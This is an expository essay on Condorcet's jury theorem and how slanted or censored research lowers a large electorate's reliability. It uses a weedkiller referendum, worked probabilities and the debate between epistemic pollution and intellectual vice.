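# Biased and Censored Research as a Failure of Epistemic Competence in Collective Decisions

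## How a majority can be right more often than its members

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from and with one another. One of its long-standing questions is how far to trust a large group that votes on a matter of fact. Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to ban a common weedkiller, and the whole campaign is about whether it causes cancer. No voter has run a trial. Everything they believe about the weedkiller comes from studies that somebody paid for, carried out and decided to publish, and it reached them through newspapers, doctors and neighbours.

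Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a strong reason to trust a majority vote if each voter does even slightly better than a guess, and an equally strong reason to distrust it if each does slightly worse. Voters who reason well can still do worse than a guess if a manufacturer has slanted the studies they rely on or a government has suppressed some of them.

### What makes a decision correct

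A referendum can be fair and still reach the wrong answer. If every adult gets one ballot and the officials count honestly, the losers have no complaint about the procedure, even if the majority has voted to keep a weedkiller that causes cancer on sale. A dictator who banned it on a whim would have made the correct decision unfairly. Jury theorems, a family of results that began in 1785, concern only whether the decision matches the facts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* classes as an epistemic rather than a procedural standard. Theorists use the term "state of the world" for the fact that makes one of the alternatives correct. This fact has to be independent of the vote, because if the vote determined the right answer, the majority could never be wrong.

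The Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who proved the first of these theorems, applied the idea well beyond criminal trials. A correct verdict convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Swetz and Barnett explain on the Mathematical Association of America's website that Condorcet considered the correct choice in an election to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, and assumed that people voted according to their honest judgment of that good.

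Many people doubt that political questions have correct answers, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that much depends on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to state a preference, but they could apparently be wrong about whether membership is "better for the UK". (The 2016 ballot asked what the country "should" do, which can be read either way.) The weedkiller referendum also mixes the two kinds of question. Whether to ban the product depends partly on how much risk people will accept for cheaper food, and reasonable voters may never agree about that. But whether it causes cancer is an empirical question, so the doubt has little force there.

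The political theorist Camilo Ardila (2020), in *Book Review*, asks how anyone could know that a democratic method finds the right answers without already knowing them, which would seem to make the method superfluous. Part of the reply is that people trust a thermometer without knowing the temperature beforehand, because they have other grounds for thinking it reliable. Trusting a vote likewise requires grounds for thinking that the voters are good judges of the question.

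### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet published his result in an *Essai* on applying probability to majority decisions. He wanted to know how much assurance a court or an assembly could offer the people bound by its decisions. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007, in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*) writes that he calculated that a just society should want a probability of 144,767 in 144,768, or 0.999993, that a criminal conviction was correct. The theorem fell into neglect after his death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s.

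A group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote. Exactly one alternative is correct, and the number of voters is odd, so there are no ties. Condorcet's conclusion depends on the assumptions that voters are competent, independent and sincere.

A person's competence is the probability that they judge a question of the given kind correctly, and a person is competent if that probability exceeds one half. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that everybody has the same competence, p. In *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, List and Pettit (2003) explain that a voter with a competence of 0.6 has a 0.6 chance of judging a proposition true if it is true, and a 0.6 chance of judging it false if it is false. A voter who called every product dangerous would not meet the second condition, because they would be right about every dangerous product but wrong about every safe one.

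Independence means that, given the state of the world, whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. Sincerity means that people vote for the alternative they believe is correct.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters, n, and approaches 1 as n goes to infinity. This probability is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

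Three voters are enough to show the effect. Suppose each has a competence of 0.6, the figure used in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022). All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, while each voter is right 60% of the time. The gain comes from cases in which two voters who are right outvote one who is wrong.

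For larger groups, List and Pettit's analogy of a coin weighted towards the truth is useful. Each toss stands for one voter, and heads, which has a 0.6 chance, stands for a correct vote. In ten tosses the most likely result is six heads, but four would not be surprising. In a thousand tosses, fewer than five hundred heads would be extremely unlikely. The expected share of heads is 60% however many tosses there are, ten percentage points above a tie, but the spread around that share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. With 101 voters, one standard deviation is about five points, so a tie is about two standard deviations below the expected result, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

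When voters are less competent, it takes more of them to make the majority equally reliable. At a competence of 0.51, the expected lead over a tie is one percentage point instead of ten, so it takes roughly a hundred times as many voters, about 10,000, to reach the same 98%. Modern electorates are far bigger than that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters with a competence of 0.51 would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987, or a chance of error of around one in eight billion. They see this figure as a reason to question the assumptions rather than as a description of any real democracy, chiefly because real voters share evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes.

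### What the assumptions ask of voters

Members need not be equally competent for a large majority to be reliable. Owen, Grofman and Feld show in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, provided the members' average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. However, adding members does not always help. If two people with a competence of 0.6 join an expert with a competence of 0.9, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. A large enough group does better than the expert, since a majority of 101 voters with a competence of 0.6 is right 98% of the time, but a committee of three or five can do worse than its best member.

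A majority's advantage over its members depends on their judging independently. If 101 voters all copy the same neighbour, their majority is only as reliable as the neighbour. Partial copying also does damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter reports a result for groups in which each member follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. The majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each member's competence. The limit is one in six for a competence of 0.6 and just under 2% for a competence of 0.51, so a little deference is enough to keep even a very large electorate of barely competent voters from becoming nearly infallible.

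List and Pettit point out that people who learn the theorem have a reason to stop thinking for themselves, since the majority is more likely to be right than they are. Deferring to the majority does no harm if everyone first forms a private judgement, reveals it truthfully and then votes with the majority of those judgements, because the vote is then unanimous and as reliable as before. But if people skip the private judgement and rely on the efforts of others, the majority they defer to reflects less and less independent thought.

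Even people who all want the right answer can have a reason to vote against their own opinion. In the handbook chapter's example, one of eleven jurors has private information that points to guilt. That juror's vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. The evidence would then be six to five for guilt, which is too narrow a margin to convict, so the juror should vote to acquit. If all eleven have such information and reason this way, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty. This problem matters for small juries and for the design of voting rules, but in a national referendum the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote honestly will outweigh the strategic reason not to.

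### Below one half

The mathematics works the same way whether voters tend to be right or wrong, just as a coin weighted towards either side will, over enough tosses, land on that side more often. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* states that when competence is below one half, adding voters lowers the chance of a correct majority, and the best jury has one member. The table gives the chance of a correct majority, to the nearest per cent, at four levels of competence.

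| Number of voters | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 47% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 42% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99% | 74% | 26% | under 1% |
| 10,001 | over 99% | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

In the two middle columns, individuals are right with probability 0.51 and 0.49, a difference so small that it would take thousands of answers to tell them apart by their track records. Yet the majority in an electorate of 10,001 such people is almost always right at 0.51 and almost always wrong at 0.49. So if a small influence on individual judgement moves everyone from just above one half to just below, the size of the electorate, which had made it reliable, makes error nearly certain.

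Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people should not stay below one half for long, because anyone who discovers that he is wrong more often than right can become competent overnight by reversing all his judgements. The argument works well where people quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. It works poorly for the weedkiller. A voter who has read ten reassuring studies and no alarming ones has no list of past mistakes to learn from, and if the cancers take twenty years to appear, the correction will arrive long after the vote. He would also need to know that the evidence was misleading before he could correct for it, and if he knew that, it would be unlikely to mislead him.

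### Why democrats want the theorem

Many defenders of democracy prefer not to justify it by its ability to reach right answers. The philosopher David Estlund describes three reasons for this in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. There may be no right answers in politics. If there are, it is unclear why the mass of people should be good at finding them, and anyone who cares about finding them may end up giving power to a wise elite.

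Condorcet's theorem offers an answer to the worry about elites because it favours the large group even when some people know more than others, provided the members are somewhat better than chance and judge for themselves. This appeals to the political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, whose *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* reinterprets the independence and competence assumptions so that jury theorems apply more widely, then uses the theorems to compare real political practices and institutions. Estlund, however, rejects the competence assumption and, in words that appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, finds the theorem "too shaky a basis". John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough.

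According to Ardila, Goodin and Spiekermann hold that the majority's authority is "conditional on favourable epistemic circumstances", and they treat the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016 as cases in which lies had undermined those conditions. This position is coherent, but if a defender explains every unwelcome result as a breach of the conditions, no result can count against the theory. Avoiding this requires a way to tell whether voters are competent on a question without first looking at how they voted.

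The theorem takes voters' competence as a given number and does not explain how to achieve it. The proof is the same whether that competence comes from good schooling, luck or a well-run research system. The voting theorist Arnold Urken (Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*) notes that the *Essai* repeatedly ranks voters' competence above every other structural factor in a decision. In Daston's account, Condorcet believed that instruction and the habit of examining one's own beliefs made people fit to judge, and he reserved the word "prejudice" for false beliefs that the powerful had instilled in everyone else.

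Voters in the weedkiller referendum might be well educated and free of prejudice in that sense, and might carefully weigh every study they came across. Their competence could still be 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which studies those were.

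## What misleading shared evidence does to a group's judgement

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. Suppose everyone in the weedkiller referendum votes alone, without discussing the question with anyone, but most of them have read the same ten studies. Most voters will be right if the studies are right, but if the studies are wrong, most will make the same mistake and the majority vote will not correct it.

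Shared evidence limits how reliable a group can become, however many voters join it. If the evidence is more likely to be misleading than sound, adding voters makes the group less reliable.

### Advisers who never speak to one another

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that wants to know, towards the end of 2007, whether a recession is imminent. US house prices are starting to fall. The government asks a group of economic advisers, prevents them from communicating, and adopts the majority's view. They use the case to show that consulting more and more advisers would not bring the government ever closer to certainty. The advisers all read the same public figures, and if those figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will forecast growth just before a crash. The advisers may also share a faulty theory, for example about how closely the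 prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) move together. Even the weather could link their votes, if it gives them all headaches that make them forecast badly.

The figures, the theory and the weather are common causes because each influences several people's judgements at once. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if events coincide more often than they would by chance, and none affects the others, they have a common cause, and that the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. If the government knew exactly how misleading the figures were, it would learn nothing more about the next adviser from one adviser's mistake. But it does not know this, so each mistake is a reason to expect others.

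Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give a simple test for this kind of dependence. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will suspect that the evidence in court was highly misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to vote to acquit as well. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

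### Evidence between the truth and the vote

Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, as if every juror had seen the crime scene from a different angle. But jurors in a courtroom all hear the same witnesses, and most legal systems don't let them use evidence from outside the trial. A larger jury therefore adds only more interpretations of the same evidence.

Dietrich and List therefore assume that the truth affects what evidence turns up, and affects votes only through that evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, whether the defendant did it makes no difference to anyone's vote.

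Goodin and Spiekermann then imagine an ideal observer, the "best responder", who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as possible. Even the best responder would sometimes reach the wrong conclusion, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and that person has no alibi. In their model, each juror must have a better than even chance of voting as the best responder would. This requirement concerns how jurors interpret evidence, so a juror who meets it may still be wrong about the defendant most of the time if the evidence is bad enough.

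In the weedkiller referendum, suppose that each voter has a 0.8 probability of following the evidence, meaning voting as the best responder would, and otherwise misreads a study or trusts a hunch. Suppose also that the evidence is sound with probability 0.7 and misleading with probability 0.3. The probability that a voter follows sound evidence is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the probability that a voter fails to follow misleading evidence is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The voter is right in both cases, so each voter has a 62% chance of being right.

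With three voters, the chance that at least two follow the evidence is 0.896. The majority is right with probability 0.7 × 0.896 + 0.3 × 0.104, or about 66%. More generally, if s is the probability that the evidence is sound and M is the probability that a majority follows it, the majority is right with probability s × M + (1 − s) × (1 − M). As the group grows, M approaches 1 and the majority's chance of being right approaches s, which is 70% here.

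The table compares these results with what Condorcet's formula would give for independent voters who are each right 62% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority follows the evidence | Majority is right, with shared evidence | Majority is right, if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 68% |
| 11 | 99% | 70% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99% | 70% | 99% |

Eleven voters get almost all the benefit of a larger group, because voting leaves few of the mistakes people make in reading the evidence at that size. Voting does not correct mistakes in the evidence itself. Dietrich and List point out that earlier models of dependent votes, such as those with opinion leaders, usually kept Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group approaches certainty, provided the votes were not too closely correlated. In their own model, the group's accuracy approaches a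 limit below certainty.

With the same numbers, the dependence between voters is strong. A voter picked at random has a 62% chance of being right. If another voter turns out to have been wrong, the probability that the evidence is misleading rises from 30% to 63%, so the first voter's chance of being right drops to 42%.

Large majorities are also less informative than they look. Suppose an outsider thinks beforehand that the weedkiller is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that the evidence is sound with probability 0.7 either way. After a unanimous vote by millions of people, the outsider should be only 70% confident in the result. An 80–20 split in a very large electorate would justify the same confidence, because either result shows which way the evidence points but not whether it is sound. Dietrich and List conclude that if "beyond reasonable doubt" means a probability of guilt above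 95%, then in some cases even a unanimous vote to convict by ten million jurors would not be enough.

### Why independence and competence come apart

An obvious repair is to hold the common causes fixed and then apply Condorcet's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result the conditional jury theorem. The theorem holds fixed a set of facts, which can include the shared evidence and every other common cause. It assumes that, whatever those facts are, the votes are independent and every voter is competent given them. The probability that the majority is right then again approaches certainty as the group grows.

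Voters can be competent overall and still be usually wrong when the evidence is misleading. In the weedkiller example, each voter's competence is 80% if the evidence is sound and 20% if it is misleading, and 62% is the weighted average of the two. The votes are independent only if the evidence is held fixed, which means considering separately the cases in which voters are usually wrong.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, traces many disputes about the theorem to a shift between two kinds of claim. Judges seem competent because they are right in most criminal cases. They also seem independent because, given the evidence in a particular case, nothing connects one judge's secret vote with another's. But the competence claim is about a case drawn at random from a large class, while the independence claim is about a single case with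 its own evidence, so these arguments don't justify both premises at once.

A defender of the theorem also can't simply check that voters are competent on the question at hand. An onlooker can often see that the evidence strongly favours one answer and predict that nearly everyone will vote for it, but this shows only that the voters' competence on this question is either very high or very low. To tell which, the onlooker would have to know whether the evidence is misleading, and Dietrich argues that one can hardly know this without already knowing the right answer.

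### A theorem that allows for bad evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the common causes fixed but make a weaker assumption about voters' competence. Their result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, allows voters to be incompetent on some questions. It requires only a "tendency to competence", which means that, for a question drawn at random, voters' competence is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.51 must be at least as likely as 0.49, and 0.8 at least as likely as 0.2. The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally competent on any one question.

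If this holds, and votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, larger groups are at least as likely to be right as smaller ones. As a group grows, its probability of being right approaches the probability that the facts are truth-conducive plus half the probability that they are neutral, since a majority vote on neutral facts is no better than a coin toss. This limit is 1, as in Condorcet's theorem, only if voters are always competent. If the evidence on the weedkiller were truth-conducive with probability 0.6, neutral with 0.2 and misleading with 0.2, a very large electorate would be right about 70% of the time (0.6 plus half of 0.2).

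In the simpler version of the example, the evidence is sound 70% of the time and misleading 30% of the time. This satisfies the premise because a competence of 0.8 is more likely than a competence of 0.2. The group therefore improves from 62% to 66% to 70%.

Voters can be right more often than not on average and still form an unreliable group. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who face easy and difficult questions equally often, and who are right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. Each voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group of them is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only half the time, and the government would do better to ask one adviser. The premise fails because a competence of 0.49 is common and one of 0.51 never occurs.

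Goodin and Spiekermann develop a related result, the best responder corollary, in the chapter *Independence Revisited* of their book. It covers the whole decision situation, which includes the evidence and every other common cause. If votes are independent given that situation, and each voter is more likely than not to vote as the best responder would, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly do the same. The majority is then as likely to be right as the best responder. Dietrich and List had already proved the corresponding result for shared evidence.

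The corollary does not assume that the evidence is usually good, so a large group can match the best responder perfectly and still be wrong most of the time.

### When the evidence is more often misleading than sound

Now suppose the evidence on the weedkiller is sound with probability 0.4. The voters are as good at reading studies as before, so they still follow the evidence with probability 0.8. One voter is right 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), three voters are right 42% of the time, and a huge electorate is right 40% of the time.

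The tendency to competence has failed, since a competence of 0.2 now occurs with probability 0.6 and a competence of 0.8 with probability 0.4. When the evidence is misleading, the voters who get the answer right have misread or ignored the studies, and a larger group outvotes them more reliably. A single voter is less likely to be right than a coin toss, but more likely than the electorate, only because one voter is more likely than a majority to misread or ignore misleading evidence.

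This need not happen on many questions. A weedkiller manufacturer has a strong reason to influence research on weedkillers but none to spend money influencing research on bridge design. A country might hold 100 referendums on factual questions, with evidence that is sound with probability 0.7 on 90 of them and 0.4 on the other ten, which concern products whose makers have influenced the research. Over all 100, a huge electorate would be right 67% of the time and a single voter about 60%, so anyone who checked the overall record would conclude that the country was right to trust the majority. On the ten questions about products, however, the electorate would be right 40% of the time and a single voter 44%.

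Dietrich notes that people can always be made to look incompetent by picking out an artificial class of questions they get wrong, and argues that voters should be competent across natural classes, such as all decisions to convict or acquit. Questions on which an interested company paid for most of the research are not an artificial class in this sense, because an auditor could list them from funding records without knowing any of the answers. Being on the list would not prove that the evidence on a question was misleading, since a company can pay for accurate research, but it would be a reason not to assume that the overall average applied there.

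The average may also not show which mistakes a group makes. Dietrich and List's model has separate probabilities that the evidence is sound when a defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A manufacturer wants reassuring evidence whether or not its product is safe, so the two probabilities may be very different for its products. Suppose 50 of 100 weedkillers are dangerous, and the evidence is sound for all 50 safe ones but only 20 of the dangerous ones. A huge electorate that follows the evidence will judge 70 of the 100 correctly, the same figure as in the first example, but all 30 of its mistakes will leave a dangerous product on sale.

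In that situation, a vote to ban a weedkiller would be excellent evidence that it was dangerous, but a vote to keep one on sale would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. The electorate would approve 80 products, of which 50 were safe, so its approval would raise the probability that a product was safe only from 50% to 62.5%.

### Whether discussion helps

Discussion before a vote used to be awkward for defenders of Condorcet's theorem because it seemed to make voters more competent but less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the conflict by counting the discussion among the common causes that they hold fixed. They build on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between voting for something because a neighbour is voting for it and voting for it because the neighbour has argued for it persuasively. Only the first, blind copying, makes one vote depend directly on another.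 The remaining question is whether discussion makes people more likely to be right.

There are good reasons to think discussion often improves a group's judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model discussion as an exchange of sources, which can be facts, arguments or points of view. Each source supports one option more or less strongly, and voters add up the strengths of the sources they know. Without discussion, a vote can waste evidence in several ways. A source that many people know influences too many votes. A voter with strong evidence has no more weight than a voter with weak evidence. Two facts that matter only in combination have little effect if nobody knows both. Discussion can ease all of these problems, but Dietrich and Spiekermann find five kinds of exception, in which it does harm by giving widely known sources even more influence.

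Their basic model assumes that every source leans towards the truth and that different sources err independently. Ten studies slanted by the same manufacturer might meet neither condition. Suppose discussion helps voters in the weedkiller example read the evidence better, so that they follow it with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. If the evidence is sound with probability 0.7, a single voter's chance of being right rises from 62% to 68%. If it is sound with probability 0.4, that chance falls from 44% to 41%. A huge electorate's chance stays at 70% or 40%, because its majority was already following the evidence almost perfectly.

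Sharing sources can turn a correct majority into a mistaken one. Suppose five voters are deciding whether to ban a weedkiller that is in fact dangerous. The manufacturer has paid for nine studies, each of which supports safety with a strength of 1, and an independent team has produced one study that supports danger with a strength of 3. Three voters have each read the independent study and two company studies, so they lean towards danger by 3 to 2. The other two have read only company studies. The vote is three to two for a ban. If the five first share everything they have read, each will count 9 for safety and 3 for danger, and they will vote unanimously to keep the product on sale. Adding up the studies would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated. If the same influence shaped all nine company studies, they deserve far less weight than nine separate findings.

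The case for discussion is strongest when someone in the group has a source without the fault or knows about the fault. If one voter can tell the others who paid for the nine studies and how that affected them, the group has new evidence, and the best responder to the larger body of evidence may reach a different conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly links the value of discussion to diversity, since people who already know the same things have little to tell one another. It also says that discussion usually improves judgement but sometimes spreads misleading evidence. If everyone in a town relies on the same ten studies and nobody knows how they came about, a week of careful debate would probably make people more confident without making them better informed.

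### The evidence as a bottleneck

If a large electorate can do no better than its evidence, its judgement is limited by the expertise of the people who produce that evidence, and much of the credit for a correct vote belongs to them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that Condorcet's theorem would free democracy from its dependence on a knowledgeable few, because adding voters cannot make up for a shortage of good research.

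Other political systems face the same limit. If the evidence in the weedkiller studies had a 70% chance of being sound, a dictator who interpreted it perfectly would be right 70% of the time, just like the huge electorate. If that chance were 40%, the dictator would be right 40% of the time.

This defends democracy against its rivals only if they all rely on the same evidence. A small body of officials might do better than the public if it could demand a company's unpublished data, and a ruler who punished scientists for unwelcome findings might have worse evidence than a democracy would. So the comparison between systems depends partly on what research each encourages and who gets to see it. Even if a dictator would have made the same mistake, it still harms the people living near the sprayed fields.

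Goodin and Spiekermann recommend making decision situations more truth-conducive through measures such as finding better alternatives to vote on, removing bad or confusing ones and improving the evidence base. They also suggest small deliberative bodies to advise the electorate. To make voters more independent, they propose steps including public funding of elections, public broadcasting and a larger number of independent opinion leaders. The political philosopher Lisa Herzog, in *Why democracies need epistemic infrastructures*, likewise thinks it is more useful to ask what "epistemic infrastructures" democracies need than to argue over whether knowledge counts for or against democracy. In her view, democracies have to use expert knowledge without handing decisions over to experts.

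The example shows why improving the evidence deserves priority in a large electorate. Teaching voters to read studies better, so that they follow the evidence with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, would raise a single voter's chance of being right from 62% to 66% but leave the electorate's at 70%. Increasing the probability that the evidence is sound from 0.7 to 0.8 would raise the electorate's chance to 80%. Education can still raise the electorate's maximum chance of being right if it teaches people to notice weaknesses that would otherwise have misled them. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend education because it can turn difficult questions into easier ones.

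More research helps most when the new studies do not share the faults of the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the extreme case in which every voter produces a separate piece of evidence, as when many doctors each test the same patient for a virus. If the tests were independent given the truth and each was more likely right than wrong, the majority could be almost certain to be right. But something in the patient's physiology might make every test unreliable. Likewise, if three teams study the weedkiller, each with a 0.7 probability of being right, and their errors are independent, most of their findings will be correct 78% of the time. If one company pays all three and influences them in the same way, they may be no more reliable than a single team.

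## Whether the failure lies in people or in their surroundings

A voter who carefully reads ten slanted studies and votes to keep a dangerous weedkiller on sale has made a mistake, but it seems unfair to call them incompetent. The word usually suggests laziness or poor reasoning, but in Condorcet's theorem it means only that someone is wrong more often than right about a certain kind of question. The difference affects who deserves the blame for a mistaken vote and what might prevent another.

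### Two towns and their libraries

Imagine two towns whose residents are equally intelligent and read equally carefully. Each town has one library, and residents have no other source of information about farm and household products. The first town's library has every study ever done. In the second town, someone has secretly removed many of the studies that found harm and pushed the remaining volumes together to hide the gaps.

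Each town votes on whether to ban each of 100 products. Eighty of them are dangerous, since towns rarely vote on products that nobody has reason to suspect. The evidence in the full library supports the right decision for 90 products, 72 dangerous and 18 safe. The evidence in the pruned library supports the right decision for all 20 safe products but only 20 of the dangerous ones. Residents of both towns follow their library's evidence with probability 0.8, like the voters in the weedkiller referendum.

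A resident of the first town is right 74% of the time, and a resident of the second 44%. If a family from each town swapped houses, each would acquire the other's competence as soon as it started using the new library, though neither would read any better or worse.

The case for calling this a failure of competence has three premises:

1. A person's competence on a class of questions is how reliably that person answers them correctly.
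2. Slanted research makes the people who depend on it less reliable on the questions it covers.
3. People can depend on slanted research without reasoning any worse than they did before.

If all three are true, slanted research can lower people's competence without making them less rational.

The second premise needs a qualification, because a slant towards the truth can make people more reliable. Suppose 92 of the 100 products were safe. The full library's evidence would be correct for 90 of the 100. The pruned library's evidence would be correct for all 92 safe products and two of the eight dangerous ones, or 94 in total. The theft would therefore increase overall accuracy, but six dangerous products would now look safe, compared with about one before.

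List and Pettit's definition of competence avoids this problem because it requires a voter to be reliable both when a proposition is true and when it is false. A resident of the second town has an 80% chance of recognising a safe product but only a 35% chance of recognising a dangerous one, regardless of how many safe and dangerous products come to a vote. The premise holds if it refers to how reliably voters judge the products whose dangers someone wanted to hide.

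### Whether competence is the same as reliability

The first premise conflicts with how people usually talk about competence. If someone switches two patients' charts and a surgeon flawlessly removes a healthy kidney, her colleagues won't conclude that she is a bad surgeon.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa accommodates both uses of the word by dividing competence into skill, condition and situation. A driver needs to know how to drive, to be awake and sober, and to be on a road that isn't covered in ice. Someone with all three has what Sosa calls complete competence. A good driver on an icy road still has the skill but isn't in a position to drive safely. Residents of the second town have the skill to read studies and are in a fit condition to do so, but their situation is bad.

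Condorcet's probability depends on all three parts. Sosa's notion of skill concerns how well someone would do in suitable circumstances, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how well people do in their actual circumstances. The second town's residents would have voted well with a better library, but that doesn't make their actual vote more reliable.

Alvin Goldman's 1976 fake-barn example shows that surroundings can matter even when someone is right. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a real barn in plain view, but he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look just like barns from the road. Goldman holds, though some philosophers disagree, that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, since he would have believed the same thing in front of a facade. A resident of the second town who correctly judges a product safe is in much the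 same position, because the shelves would probably have looked just as reassuring if the product had been dangerous.

Henry also shows that reliability depends on the class of questions. He is almost never wrong about barns in the country as a whole, but he is nearly always wrong in this district. The second town's residents might likewise be right 74% of the time about bridges and tides, since nobody has tampered with the books on those subjects. An average over all subjects would hide how often they are wrong about products, just as the overall record hid the bad votes among the 100 referendums.

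The class therefore has to suit the purpose. Michael Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* describes a method called calibration, which checks how well democracies do on less controversial questions and extrapolates to the controversial ones. In the second town, this method would estimate 74% for product votes when the true figure is 44%. Calibration works only if the evidence on disputed questions is about as good as that on undisputed ones.

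### What depends on the label

Goodin and Spiekermann's book classes the second town's problem as a systematically misleading choice situation, which it discusses separately from failures of competence. This fits their standard for voters, the best responder, who is an imagined ideal reader of the available evidence. Both towns score 80% by that standard.

The label does not change the result of a vote, but it can affect what people do about a bad result. Someone who hears that voters are incompetent may want to educate them or give more power to the better informed. Neither would help the second town, which needs its missing studies back. If only its best readers voted, they would do slightly worse than ordinary residents, because they would follow the misleading evidence more closely.

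"Failure of competence" is accurate in Condorcet's sense, since the second town's voters are wrong more often than right about these products. The term is misleading when someone takes it to mean that the fault lies in how the voters read.

### Pollution or vice

Philosophers disagree most about the third premise, that people can end up with badly mistaken beliefs while reasoning well. Neil Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, compares such people to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters tampered with the map. If the tourist had no reason to suspect the map, the fault lies in the information and not in the tourist's reasoning. Levy had begun a book that blamed bad beliefs on irrationality, but changed his mind while writing it during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

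His main examples are climate change denial, creationism and opposition to vaccines. In these cases the good evidence is still available, and anyone can find out what most experts think. They resemble a third town, whose library has every genuine study but also hundreds of counterfeits in identical bindings. Its residents can't repeat the experiments, so they have to decide which authors to trust.

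People use what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how others have responded to it. Examples include an author's qualifications and agreement among experts. Levy argues that people with good beliefs and people with bad ones both defer to sources that seem trustworthy, and that the main difference is whether those sources are reliable.

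He uses "epistemic pollution" for things that make the signs of expertise less reliable. For example, a small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians, and many people mistook its statement on gender reassignment surgery for the profession's view. The much larger American Academy of Pediatrics viewed the surgery more favourably. Drug companies also worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. The discovery also made genuine journals look less trustworthy.

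Epistemic pollution can mislead experts too. In the early 1990s the historian of science Naomi Oreskes taught students at Dartmouth College "both sides" of a supposed debate about acid rain, using a soil scientist's arguments that other researchers had refuted years earlier. She later described her mistake in *Merchants of Doubt*, her book with Erik Conway about industry campaigns against science.

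Quassim Cassam's *Vice Epistemology* presents the main opposing view. It defines intellectual character vices as traits that impede effective and responsible inquiry, such as gullibility and closed-mindedness. One of its examples is Oliver, who thinks that government agents destroyed the World Trade Center in a controlled demolition. Reputable studies have refuted this, and Cassam thinks Oliver should have known better. He attributes the belief to Oliver's gullibility, cynicism and prejudice. Steven Nadler and Lawrence Shapiro, whose book was reviewed in *Inside Story*, likewise blame a fault of character, "epistemological stubbornness", which they consider a moral wrong when the belief causes harm.

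However, in *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy*, Cassam also warns against seeing vices where there are none. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report, later retracted, in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. By 2002 uptake of the vaccine in the UK had fallen below 85%, short of the 95% needed for herd immunity. Some commentators blamed parents' gullibility and dogmatism.

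Researchers who studied the parents found that many estimated how likely their own child was to catch a disease and how badly it would affect that child, and took little account of public health statistics. Some who refused this vaccine accepted the one for tetanus because the danger of tetanus seemed more real to them. Cassam thinks ignoring the risk to other people's children is an ethical failing, not an intellectual one.

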